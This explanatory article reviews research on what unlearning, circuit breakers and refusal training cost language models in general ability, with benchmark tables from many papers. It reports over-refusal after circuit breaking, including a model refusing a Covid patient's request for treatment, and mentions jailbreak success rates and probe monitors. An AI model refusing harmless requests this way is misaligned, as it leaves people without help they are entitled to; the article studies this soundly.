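# What unlearning, circuit breakers and refusal training cost a language model's general abilities

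## How the methods work and the small costs their authors report

Large language models learn from huge collections of text, some of which covers things their developers do not want them to pass on, such as how to make a virus spread more easily or how to break into a computer network. Retraining a model from scratch without that text is expensive, so developers usually change the finished model instead. The most common method is refusal training, in which they fine-tune the model (continue its training on a small, chosen set of examples) on conversations where it declines harmful requests. Unlearning tries to remove the unwanted knowledge from a trained model. Circuit breakers, a method from 2024, use training to alter the model's internal state during harmful output, so that the answer becomes incoherent partway through.

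All of these methods change parts of the model that it also uses for other tasks, so any of them might make it worse at law, programming or ordinary conversation. The researchers who introduced circuit breakers and RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, the best-known unlearning method for hazardous knowledge) measured this loss and found that it was small, typically a point or two on a 100-point test.

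Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, the paper that introduced RMU, explain why a developer might pay even that much. Refusal training is the main safeguard in use, but attackers can get round it with jailbreaks, prompts built to defeat the refusals. A model that has lost the knowledge has nothing to give away when the jailbreak works. (Whether RMU really makes a model lose it is a separate and harder question.)

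### The tests behind the numbers

Papers on these methods mostly measure general ability with MMLU, a test introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). Students collected its exam-style questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. The test portion has 14,079 questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. Crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at roughly 90%. A model that falls from 58% to 57% has lost one of the 33 points it had above guessing. The sampling error on a score near 60% is around 0.4 of a point, so a change of a few tenths carries little information. Researchers still use MMLU to look for side effects. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning technique, uses it to detect "collateral damage".

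Multiple-choice tests cannot show whether a model still writes a decent paragraph. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, noticed that MMLU scores did not separate chat assistants from the base models they were built on, even though users strongly preferred the assistants. Their MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories, such as writing, coding and roleplay, and another language model grades the answers out of 10. GPT-4's verdicts matched human judges' more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. But Zheng and colleagues found that model judges sometimes reward padding and accept wrong answers in maths, and they warned that grading one answer at a time, as Li and colleagues did, may miss subtle differences. The test is also short, so taking one point off four of the 80 questions lowers the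 average by 0.05.

WMDP measures the knowledge that unlearning targets. It has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them about the precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, leaving out the most sensitive material. Successful unlearning lowers accuracy to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Li and colleagues also withheld 122 biology questions they judged too sensitive to publish. One of their models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public questions are a fair proxy for more sensitive ones.

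### How RMU works

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token (a word or a piece of one) has an activation, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. RMU disrupts these activations on hazardous text and is designed to preserve them on other text. It uses two copies of the model, one that is trained and one kept frozen as a reference, and two sets of text. The forget set contains biology papers and GitHub passages about offensive hacking. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The WMDP questions are not used in training, but the biology papers include the ones the question writers worked from.

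A run starts by drawing a random vector $\mathbf{u}$ of length one, which then stays fixed. The forget loss pulls the activations at one chosen layer $\ell$ towards $c$ times that vector, for every token of a hazardous text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $M(t)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for token $t$, and $L_f$ is the number of tokens in the text. The direction of $\mathbf{u}$ is arbitrary. The damage comes from the length of the activations. Li and colleagues found that oversized activations in an early layer are hard for later layers to process. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject, but further experiments showed that the increase in length caused the damage, not the steering.

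The retain loss penalises any drift from the frozen model on Wikitext, and the full loss adds the two together with a weight $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right], \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

Li and colleagues tried this on three open models, setting $\alpha$ to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, 350 for Yi-34B and 1,600 for Mixtral-8x7B. They set $c$ to 6.5 for Zephyr and 300 for the other two. The layer $\ell$ was the 7th in Zephyr and Mixtral and the 15th in Yi. They trained only the feed-forward blocks in that layer and the two before it, which they believe store the model's knowledge. Each run took at most 500 updates.

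This design should spare general ability because it leaves every layer above $\ell$ unchanged. If a text produces the same activations at $\ell$ as before, the model's output probabilities are also the same. The retain loss cannot make the activations match perfectly, but with $\alpha$ in the hundreds or thousands, even a small drift on ordinary text adds a large penalty. Li and colleagues also checked text that neither loss used. In Yi-34B, activations on the forget set grew sharply after about 200 steps, while activations on general biology and computing passages stayed roughly the same size.

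This argument holds only for abilities that the retain set covers, though. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts for the retain set, but dropped them because text so close to the forget set made the model relearn what it was meant to forget. Wikitext protects general ability but does little to protect knowledge closely related to the hazardous material, where the losses in single subjects are concentrated.

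### What RMU cost on average

The scores below come from Li and colleagues. The WMDP and MMLU columns are percentages, and a lower WMDP score means more forgetting.

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 58.1 | 7.33 | 63.7 | 44.0 |
| with RMU | 57.1 | 7.10 | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| with LLMU | 44.7 | 1.00 | 59.5 | 39.5 |
| with SCRUB | 51.2 | 1.43 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
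| with SSD | 40.7 | 5.48 | 50.2 | 35.0 |
| Yi-34B | 72.6 | 7.65 | 75.3 | 49.7 |
| with RMU | 70.6 | 7.59 | 30.7 | 29.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.2 | 8.30 | 74.8 | 52.0 |
| with RMU | 67.1 | 8.17 | 34.0 | 30.8 |

Zephyr-7B lost 84% of its above-chance score on the biology questions and 3% of its above-chance score on MMLU. Yi-34B lost 89% and 4%, and Mixtral lost 82% and under 3%. The main argument that unlearning does little harm to general abilities rests on this difference, which holds across three models of quite different sizes.

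Li and colleagues left chemistry out of the unlearning runs because they doubted that the benefits would outweigh the loss of general ability. The chemistry scores are therefore a further check on whether unlearning made the models worse overall, since a general decline would have lowered them along with the others. They mostly held steady. Zephyr scored 45.8 before and after, Mixtral fell from 55.2 to 54.7, and Yi fell somewhat more, from 58.6 to 55.4.

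The other unlearning methods tested on Zephyr-7B forgot less than RMU and damaged the model's general abilities far more. LLMU trains the model away from its own predictions on the unwanted text. SCRUB trains a copy of the model so that its outputs differ from the original's on the forget set and match them on the retain set. SSD finds the weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set and shrinks them. After SCRUB, the model still scored 51.2 on MMLU, but its MT-Bench grade fell to 1.43. Using both tests helps because a model can still pick correct multiple-choice answers after it has lost the ability to hold a conversation.

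As a ranking of methods the comparison deserves some caution. SCRUB and SSD were designs for image classifiers, Li and colleagues did the adapting and tuning themselves, and they point out that SCRUB is known to do badly without access to most of the relevant training data. Still, the pattern has lasted. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026), models that unlearned the biology material scored 31.9 on MMLU with preference optimisation and 22.3, below guessing, with weighted gradient ascent, against 57.1 with RMU. (The RMU figure matches the 2024 one to the decimal, so it probably describes the same released model and should not count as a second measurement.)

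### How circuit breakers work

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, adapted RMU, which three of them had also worked on, to target harmful answers of any kind instead of a field of knowledge. Their technique is called Representation Rerouting (RR). Like RMU, it uses a frozen original model, an altered copy and two sets of text. The harmful set contains harmful requests and replies that an uncensored language model wrote. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refuses most such requests, so for models like it, Zou and colleagues removed the requests and kept the replies, to reach the internal state in which a model is producing harm. The retain set contains ordinary instructional conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous, plus some proper refusals for Llama-3.

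The two losses compare the old and new internal representations of the same text:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\mathrm{rep}_{\text{old}}(x_s),\, \mathrm{rep}_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \lVert \mathrm{rep}_{\text{old}}(x_r) - \mathrm{rep}_{\text{new}}(x_r)\rVert_2$$

The cosine is 1 when the two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Minimising $\mathcal{L}_s$ on harmful text $x_s$ therefore turns the new representation away from the old one. The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, so training stops turning the representation once it reaches a right angle. On retain text $x_r$, the second loss is the distance between the old and new representations, which training keeps small. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which uses circuit breaking as a leading baseline for its own safeguard, describes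 the aim as scrambling the model's processing of harmful examples. In practice, a model under attack may begin a harmful answer and then drift into meaningless text.

The weights on the two losses shift as training goes on. At step $t$ of $T$ the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

So at the start, the retain loss has zero weight and training only disrupts the harmful representations. By the last step, both losses have weight $\alpha/2$. Unlike the $\alpha$ in RMU, this one scales the whole loss; it was 5 for Mistral-7B and 10 for Llama-3-8B. The losses apply at layers 10 and 20. Zou and colleagues left the original weights unchanged and trained small add-on matrices in the first 21 layers, which they found more stable and better at preserving ability. Training took 150 steps, or 20 minutes on a single GPU.

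Using a cosine loss instead of RMU's random target also seems to have preserved some ability. When Zou and colleagues tried the RMU loss in their own set-up, training on Llama-3 failed to converge. On Mistral, the RMU loss blocked more attacks than the cosine loss (2.8% succeeded, against 7.0%), but the model scored 7.1 on MT-Bench instead of 7.5.

### What circuit breakers cost on average

With circuit breakers, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score fell from 65.6 to 65.0 on MMLU and from 8.05 to 8.00 on MT-Bench. Mistral-7B-Instruct's fell from 59.1 to 58.9 and from 7.60 to 7.53. The share of attacks that got a harmful answer fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral. Zou and colleagues report that performance dropped by "less than 1%" in their tests, which is correct for MMLU and MT-Bench. Most of these drops in score are also too small for the tests to distinguish from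 zero.

The claim holds less well on individual tests. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the likeliest continuation of a passage, Llama fell from 78.6 to 76.8 and Mistral from 84.8 to 82.6, or more than 2% each. Scores rose on other tests, with Mistral gaining 1.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and Mistral's six-test average did not change. In a trial with software agents, Llama's score for calling outside tools correctly rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0. These scores don't measure how often a model with circuit breakers refuses harmless requests that it previously answered.

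This comparison does not measure how refusal training affects general abilities. Meta had already trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests before Zou and colleagues began, so any loss of ability from that training is in both the "before" and "after" scores and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Measuring that loss requires other experiments. The Mistral scores do not measure it either. Their baseline is also labelled "Refusal Trained", but an appendix to the same paper explains that Mistral-7B had no refusal training.

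Zou and colleagues also present Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that they describe as both safer and more capable than the original. Its MT-Bench grade is 8.21 and its six-test average is 71.9, up from 68.8. This gain can't be credited to circuit breakers alone, because Cygnet combines them with other methods of controlling internal representations and the paper has no experiment that separates their effects. The available evidence suggests that circuit breakers weren't the source. About two thirds of the gain comes from HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, while the MMLU score stayed at 65.6. Circuit breakers alone had lowered Llama's HellaSwag score and left its TruthfulQA score at 51.7.

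### Later measurements by other teams

The numbers so far come from the people who invented the methods, who had every reason to tune them well. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with biology as the only target. RMU lowered MMLU from 64 to 59 and MT-Bench from 7.8 to 6.8. The circuit-breaker loss, which they repurposed for unlearning, did better, at 61 and 7.6, and reduced the biology score just as much. For each method, they picked the best of eight checkpoints, using a score that rewards both forgetting and retained ability. RMU still lowered MMLU by five points, compared with the one or two that Li and colleagues reported for a broader removal. It is hard to say whether the newer model or the lighter tuning explains the larger drop. The same unmodified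 Llama model also scores 64 in one paper and 65.6 in the other. Differences in test set-up can be as large as the losses in dispute, so only before-and-after scores from the same paper are safe to compare.

RMU reduced general abilities even more in models that reason at length before they answer. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied it to two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. MMLU fell from 53.0 to 46.0 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 73.4 to 68.2 in the 14-billion one. The average over three hard maths and science tests fell from 52.7 to 49.5 in the smaller model and from 65.7 to 48.9 in the larger. Wang and colleagues then built a variant that, among other changes, added worked maths solutions to the retain set, the text on which the model is trained to keep its activations unchanged. The reasoning averages recovered to 52.6 and 63.0, but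 MMLU barely changed (46.4 and 68.4), as one would expect if a model reliably keeps only the abilities that its retain set exercises.

How well unlearning can preserve other abilities depends partly on how much the activations on hazardous and harmless text overlap. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the retain penalty with a hard constraint. It finds the directions in the activations that the retain set barely uses and allows the edit to act only along those. The disturbance to retained text is then at most $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times the size of the edit, where $\gamma$ is the cut-off for "barely uses", which a developer can make as small as they like. But if the activations on some hazardous text lie wholly in directions that harmless text needs, no permitted edit can change them, and a developer has to give up some harmless ability to remove that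 knowledge.

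## The case that the costs are larger than the averages show

Some of the best evidence for larger losses is in the paper that introduced RMU, where Li and colleagues reported scores for four MMLU subjects separately. Virology and computer security are closest to the knowledge they were removing, while college biology and college computer science are less closely related. Each cell gives the percentage score before and after RMU.

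| Model | Virology | Computer security | College biology | College computer science | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 50.0 → 49.0 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 64.0 → 67.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

In virology, Zephyr and Yi ended up at about the score expected from guessing. Scores in the college subjects dropped much less. Most of the changes there are within sampling error for tests of 100 to 150 questions, although college biology fell in all three models.

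### Why the average hardly moves

When every MMLU question counts equally, a model can lose all of its above-chance score in virology and half of it in computer security, and still drop by less than half a point overall. Virology has 166 of the test's roughly 14,000 questions. Zephyr went from 87 right answers on them to 43, which lowers its overall score by 0.31 of a point. Computer security has 100 questions, and losing 20 right answers there lowers the score by another 0.14. If the 57 subjects count equally instead, the 26.5-point loss in virology alone lowers the average by 0.46 of a point.

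Li and colleagues wanted to remove expert-level material in fields such as virology while keeping the basics, and they write that RMU "unlearns too much". They worry about this more in cybersecurity than in biology, because most security knowledge is as useful to defenders as to attackers. They suggest giving ordinary users the unlearned model and vetted professionals the original. That would work for a virology lab, but it would do less for a biology student or the person who looks after a small company's network.

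RMU was also tested on harmless academic subjects, with textbook passages as the forget set and Zephyr as the model. When the targets were international law and professional law, the combined score on those subjects fell from 56.7 to 27.8. The score on jurisprudence, which was meant to be preserved, also fell, from 71.3 to 37.0. Jurisprudence has 108 questions, so this drop lowers the overall MMLU score by only about a quarter of a point.

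An average can overstate the side effects as well as understate them. In the law test, the whole MMLU score fell by 4.1 points, but the two targeted subjects make up nearly 12% of MMLU's questions. If every question counts equally, about 3.4 of the 4.1 points come from the removal that Li and colleagues intended.

In the economics test, by contrast, MMLU fell from 58.6 to 55.0 even though econometrics, the related subject the paper checked, lost only 4.4 points. The two targeted subjects account for 1.2 to 1.5 points of the MMLU drop, depending on the weighting. The other two points or so must have come from subjects the paper does not list, so checking an obviously related subject is not enough to find the damage.

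### Knowledge holes

MMLU can only reveal losses on four-option questions in the subjects it covers. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) looks for other losses. It defines a knowledge hole as a harmless question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly. To avoid counting intended forgetting, it excludes questions whose answers are in the forget set.

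For RMU, they used the unlearned Zephyr model that Li and colleagues released. They took 200 passages from the hazardous biology papers, drew five keywords from each and had a language model write harmless questions around them. A second model removed badly formed questions and any that the passages could help answer, which left 105 of the original 1,000. A judge model graded the answers out of 10.

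On these "adjacent" questions, the average grade fell from 7.8 to 4.5. The unlearned model got the lowest possible grade, which usually means an incomplete answer or gibberish, on 45.7% of them, while the original model never did. Meanwhile, MMLU scores fell from 58.5 to 57.4 and MT-Bench scores from 7.26 to 6.96.

The 45.7% figure is a fair estimate of how often the model fails on questions of this kind, give or take ten points, because nobody picked these 105 questions based on its failures. But the kind is narrow. The filter compared each question with only a sample of 200 passages from the material, so a few of the 105 may ask about things that RMU was supposed to remove.

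Ko and colleagues then searched for "latent" knowledge holes that a list of keywords would miss. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write questions that the unlearned model answers badly. A valid question earned the full reward of 10 if the answer was gibberish, and an invalid question earned nothing. Extra rewards for variety discouraged repetition. They kept only the questions that had earned a 10, then filtered out invalid, overlapping and very similar ones. For RMU, 75 questions remained, and the answers to 98.7% of them got the lowest grade.

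All 75 questions had already produced gibberish during the search, so the 98.7% figure mostly reflects how repeatable the failures are, not how often the model fails in ordinary use. The search does establish that such questions exist and that a program can find dozens of them. For RMU, Ko and colleagues found that the latent questions resembled the adjacent ones in meaning, and they suspect that the damage stays near the forgotten field. For example, the model could not give a coherent answer when asked how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry.

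Models trained with three other unlearning methods to stop giving harmful replies about subjects such as drugs and weapons got the lowest grade on 32% to 75% of 161 adjacent questions. The best of the three methods, a preference-based one called NPOGD, left the model's MMLU score almost unchanged, at 53.6 compared with 53.5 before.

Ko and colleagues tried to repair a model that had unlearned with LLMU, not RMU, by teaching it the lost answers again. Ordinary fine-tuning on the questions they had found raised the adjacent grade from 3.5 to 7.5, but it also raised the share of harmful responses from zero to 10%. A new search still found other gaps, with 65.5% of its questions getting the lowest grade. A variant that pulled the model's outputs back towards the original's reduced that share to 15%, but made 90% of the responses harmful again.

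They also tried adding the questions to the retain set and restarting unlearning from the beginning, and did this three times. Harmful responses stayed at zero, but the share of adjacent questions with the lowest grade went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%, and each new search found failures as easily as before. They had cut most of the original retain set to make room for the new questions, which may have contributed to the swings.

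### Less careful tuning costs more

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that even the averages can fall substantially. They used RMU and LLMU to make Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn either the WMDP topics or all of biology, which they covered with Wikipedia articles. MMLU and MT-Bench scores both dropped by more than 5% in almost every case. The exception was RMU on Zephyr with the WMDP topics, which was also the only model they hadn't trained themselves, having downloaded the version tuned by Li and colleagues.

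In the worst case described, applying LLMU to Llama with the WMDP biology material lowered MMLU from 65.1 to 51.2 and MT-Bench from 8.07 to 5.17. RMU did better with the same material, but using it to remove all of biology from Llama lowered the average over MMLU's non-biology subjects from 64.1 to 54.6.

Their way of choosing models probably made the drops larger. They looked for a saved version of each model that scored below 20% on the forgotten topic, above 50% on MMLU and above 5 on MT-Bench, and stopped when they had one. That rule doesn't favour a model that loses two points over one that loses ten. They also report that results varied a lot between saved versions from a single training run. So their numbers don't refute the small losses in the original paper, but they suggest that keeping losses that small depends on a thorough search for good settings. Che and colleagues measured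 a five-point MMLU loss with RMU on the same Llama model, which also suggests this.

### Over-refusal after circuit breaking

Circuit breakers make a model less useful mainly by causing it to stop answering some harmless requests. MMLU and MT-Bench are poor tests for this because few of their questions look dangerous.

Zou and colleagues tested for over-refusal on 500 non-toxic English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and counted incoherent answers as refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 11 requests (2.2%) before circuit breaking and 31 (6.2%) after. Mistral-7B's rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4%. They point out that Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model at the time, refused 20.6%.

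Outside testers got a much worse result. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a 2024 post, reports that the refusal rate on OR-Bench, a large set of harmless requests, rose from 4% to 38.5%.

The two results are compatible because the requests are so different. WildChat contains whatever people typed, most of which has nothing suspicious in it. OR-Bench consists of harmless requests worded to look harmful, which a model will wrongly refuse if it reacts to alarming words and ignores the meaning of the whole request. One of the testers, who posts as tbenthompson, found that the model with circuit breakers refused to help someone who had Covid, could barely breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law".

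The model refused more than a third of OR-Bench even though its training included a safeguard against over-refusal. The retain set contained harmless questions that sound dangerous, taken from XSTest, a test of over-refusal. The protection evidently did not carry over well to differently worded requests. Because the model was trained on XSTest questions, XSTest also can't serve as an independent check on it.

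How much this matters is debatable. A commenter on *Breaking Circuit Breakers* gave the example of a user asking how to install Python "without unauthorized access", and thought it acceptable to refuse such a suspicious request. Few real users write like that. But a nurse asking about overdoses or a security engineer asking about malware will often use alarming words for good reasons, and the refusal rate on a service for such people could be well above the WildChat figure.

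tbenthompson also argued that over-refusal makes the safety gains look better than they are. Any filter catches more attacks if its developer lets it raise more false alarms, so some of the improvement may come from a model that is simply more nervous. An experiment by Zou and colleagues speaks to this. They built an alternative defence out of probes, small classifiers that read the model's activations and stop the answer when they detect harm. They set the probes to refuse about as many WildChat requests as the model with circuit breakers did. On Llama, 9.0% of attacks got past the simpler probe and 6.8% got past the better one, against 3.1% for circuit breakers and 32.6% with no added defence.

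The safety gains from circuit breakers don't come only from raising more false alarms, at least when false alarms are measured on WildChat. Nobody in this exchange compared the defences at equal false-alarm rates on OR-Bench, where the result might differ. Even so, tbenthompson called the method "a major step forward in adversarial defense".

### Damaged models can still pass multiple-choice tests

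The SCRUB model kept most of its MMLU score when it could no longer hold a conversation, and the way the test was scored helps to explain this. Li and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as its next token, and took the highest as its answer. A model that would have written nonsense is still marked correct if the right letter is more probable than the other three, even when all four probabilities are tiny.

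Perplexity can reveal damage that benchmark scores miss. It measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. Doshi and Stickland measured it on ordinary web pages, where the original Zephyr scored 7.9. After LLMU had removed biology, the model scored 2.13 billion, far worse than the 32,000 it would have scored by giving every token in its 32,000-token vocabulary the same probability. Yet it had passed their selection rule, which required scores above 50% on MMLU and above 5 on MT-Bench. RMU raised perplexity much less, to 8.5 after removing the WMDP topics and 10.3 after removing all of biology.

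Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning in *Forgetting-MarI*. In one of their experiments on GPT-2 Large, a method with no mechanism for protecting general ability got the best MMLU score. This is weak evidence by itself, since a model that small probably scores close to chance on MMLU and the ranking may be noise.

In another of their experiments, two benchmark scores failed to reflect most of the damage from unlearning. They had a 1-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn three portions of a book, one after another, with a method called KL-GA, which trains the model away from the unwanted text while holding its predictions steady on the rest. Between the first removal and the third, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token of held-out text fell from 16.3% to 2.4%. Its score on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, fell only from 53.7 to 52.1, and its score on PIQA,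 a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 68.9 to 66.4.

### How precisely an edit can be aimed

The losses near the target raise the question of whether a change to a model's activations can ever be specific enough to spare them. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, approach this by measuring how far the forget set and the retain set overlap inside the model. They summarise each text as a point $\phi$ and compute

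$$E = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}(\phi_i-\mu_R)^2 + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j \in F}(\phi_j-\mu_F)^2}{(\mu_R-\mu)^2 + (\mu_F-\mu)^2}$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\mu_F$ are the averages of the retain set $R$ and the forget set $F$, and $\mu$ is the average of both together. The top line is the spread within each group and the bottom line reflects the distance between the groups, so a high $E$ means that they are hard to tell apart.

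Their method adds a training term that pulls each forget text towards a paraphrase of itself and pushes it away from the retained texts. They added this term to SimNPO, an existing unlearning method, and tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with TOFU, a benchmark that has a model forget invented authors. $E$ fell from 20.2 to 5.9, and the score for retained ability rose from 0.673 to 0.698 out of 1. RMU, which uses a random target, scored 0.656 on the same measure.

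To test whether the overlap itself causes problems, Tang and Khanna first separated the two groups without any forgetting, then ran plain SimNPO. On a smaller Llama model, this scored 0.771 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability, compared with 0.734 for SimNPO alone with the same total training. This is decent evidence that overlap is part of the cause and that developers can reduce it. But the advantage over RMU did not extend to hazardous knowledge. When used to remove the WMDP cybersecurity material from Zephyr, SimNPO with the new term scored 0.674 on the combined measure, and RMU scored 0.677.

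Most of these experiments apply unlearning once, but a deployed model may need it again each time its developer finds something else to remove. Tang and Khanna ran four removals in a row on news articles. The model trained with SimNPO lost 37.1% of the knowledge it was supposed to retain. With the extra term, it lost 3.0%, but it also forgot less of the target material with each new request.

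## What refusal training costs reasoning models

Refusal training seemed to have almost no effect on the general abilities of the chat models of 2023. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of a set of human exams before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which teaches a model to be helpful and to decline harmful requests. The average score rose from 73.7% to 74.0%, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Some individual scores changed much more. The score on the quantitative part of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while the SAT maths score fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. This training covers far more than refusals, so gains from the rest of it could have offset a loss from the refusals.

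Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, showed larger losses. Developers teach them to do this in an extra stage of training, which can undo some of a model's earlier safety training, so they have to train it for safety again. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how this second round of safety training affects reasoning.

### The safety tax

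Huang and colleagues' main model was s1.1-32B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen-32B-Instruct that another team had fine-tuned on worked reasoning. They trained all of its weights in two separate runs, each using a different dataset of 1,000 harmful requests with safe replies and going through it five times. In DirectRefusal, which they built, a short stock thought comes before an immediate refusal. In SafeChain, a DeepSeek-R1 model reasons at length about the request before replying.

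The reasoning tests were AIME 2024 (30 competition maths problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 maths problems). The last column below is the percentage of 1,000 unseen harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
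| with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

The model's accuracy fell by 7.09 percentage points with SafeChain and 30.91 with DirectRefusal, though Huang and colleagues write both figures as percentages. The relative losses were 11% and 49%. DirectRefusal made the model much safer but left it worse at these tests than the Qwen model it came from.

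A loss of 31 points is far too large to be noise. The 7.09-point loss from SafeChain is less certain, since nearly half of it comes from three AIME problems (nine right instead of twelve). On two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, DirectRefusal lowered GPQA scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered them by one point on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and by eight on LIMO-32B. It did not make LIMO-32B safer, as harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

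SafeChain had reported that training on its data could even improve reasoning on some tests. Huang and colleagues may have reached a different result partly because they used only 1,000 of the roughly 40,000 examples, and all 1,000 were harmful requests. The full set also includes harmless requests, meant to help preserve ordinary abilities.

### Is the training data to blame?

Huang and colleagues guessed that SafeChain did so little damage to the DeepSeek model because a related model had written the examples, so they were already close to what the DeepSeek model would write. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, built a method called DGR on this idea. Before training, they have the model restate the reasoning and reply of every safety example in its own words. If a rewrite runs past 5,000 tokens or comments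 on the instructions, they keep the original. Then they fine-tune as usual.

Before safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests. Ordinary fine-tuning on DirectRefusal lowered the average to 18.5%, while fine-tuning on the rewritten version lowered it to 48.7%. (The headline gain of 30.2% is in percentage points.) With R1-ACT, a dataset whose examples contain step-by-step assessments of the harm in a request, rewriting raised the average from 21.1% to 42.3%. With STAR-1, whose examples contain reasoning based on written safety policies, it raised the average only from 40.7% to 44.1%. Rewriting mostly preserved safety, though it lowered the DirectRefusal model's safety rate on a set of jailbreaks from 98.8% to 91.2%.

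In these runs, training on the rewritten data made the drop smaller, but the models still lost between 9 and 16 points. On the 32-billion-parameter version, the average fell from 68.4% to 60.1% with the rewritten data and to 47.0% with ordinary fine-tuning.

Some of the drop in scores may not reflect worse reasoning. One of the four tests, MMLU-Pro, has up to ten options per question, so guessing scores about 10%. The model trained on the original R1-ACT data scored 4.3%. A model that reasoned badly but always picked an option would score higher, so this one must often have failed to give a usable answer.

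Xie and colleagues also argue that reasoning suffers in proportion to the gap between the training data and the model's own way of writing. As they raised the number of DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they held the number at 600 and rewrote a growing share of the examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. However, the distance they plotted is between the model's answers to maths problems before and after training, not between the training data and the model's writing. A model whose maths answers no longer resemble its old, mostly correct ones will naturally get more of them wrong, so the correlation between this distance and accuracy is close to circular. The rewriting experiment is better evidence because they changed the data and measured the effect. Even so, rewriting a stock thought changes its length and variety as well as its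 style.

A cleaner test comes from *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), in which models wrote their own safety data. Each model got harmful requests with an instruction to refuse them, and harmless requests with no instruction. A safety classifier filtered out the bad replies, and the model trained on the rest. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning accuracy fell by half a point, from 64.9% to 64.4%. When it trained instead on data that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B had generated the same way, its accuracy fell by 22.6 points, to around 42%. The DeepSeek model itself scores 53.8%, so imitating a weaker reasoner doesn't fully explain the drop. Training on another model's data seems to do damage of its own.

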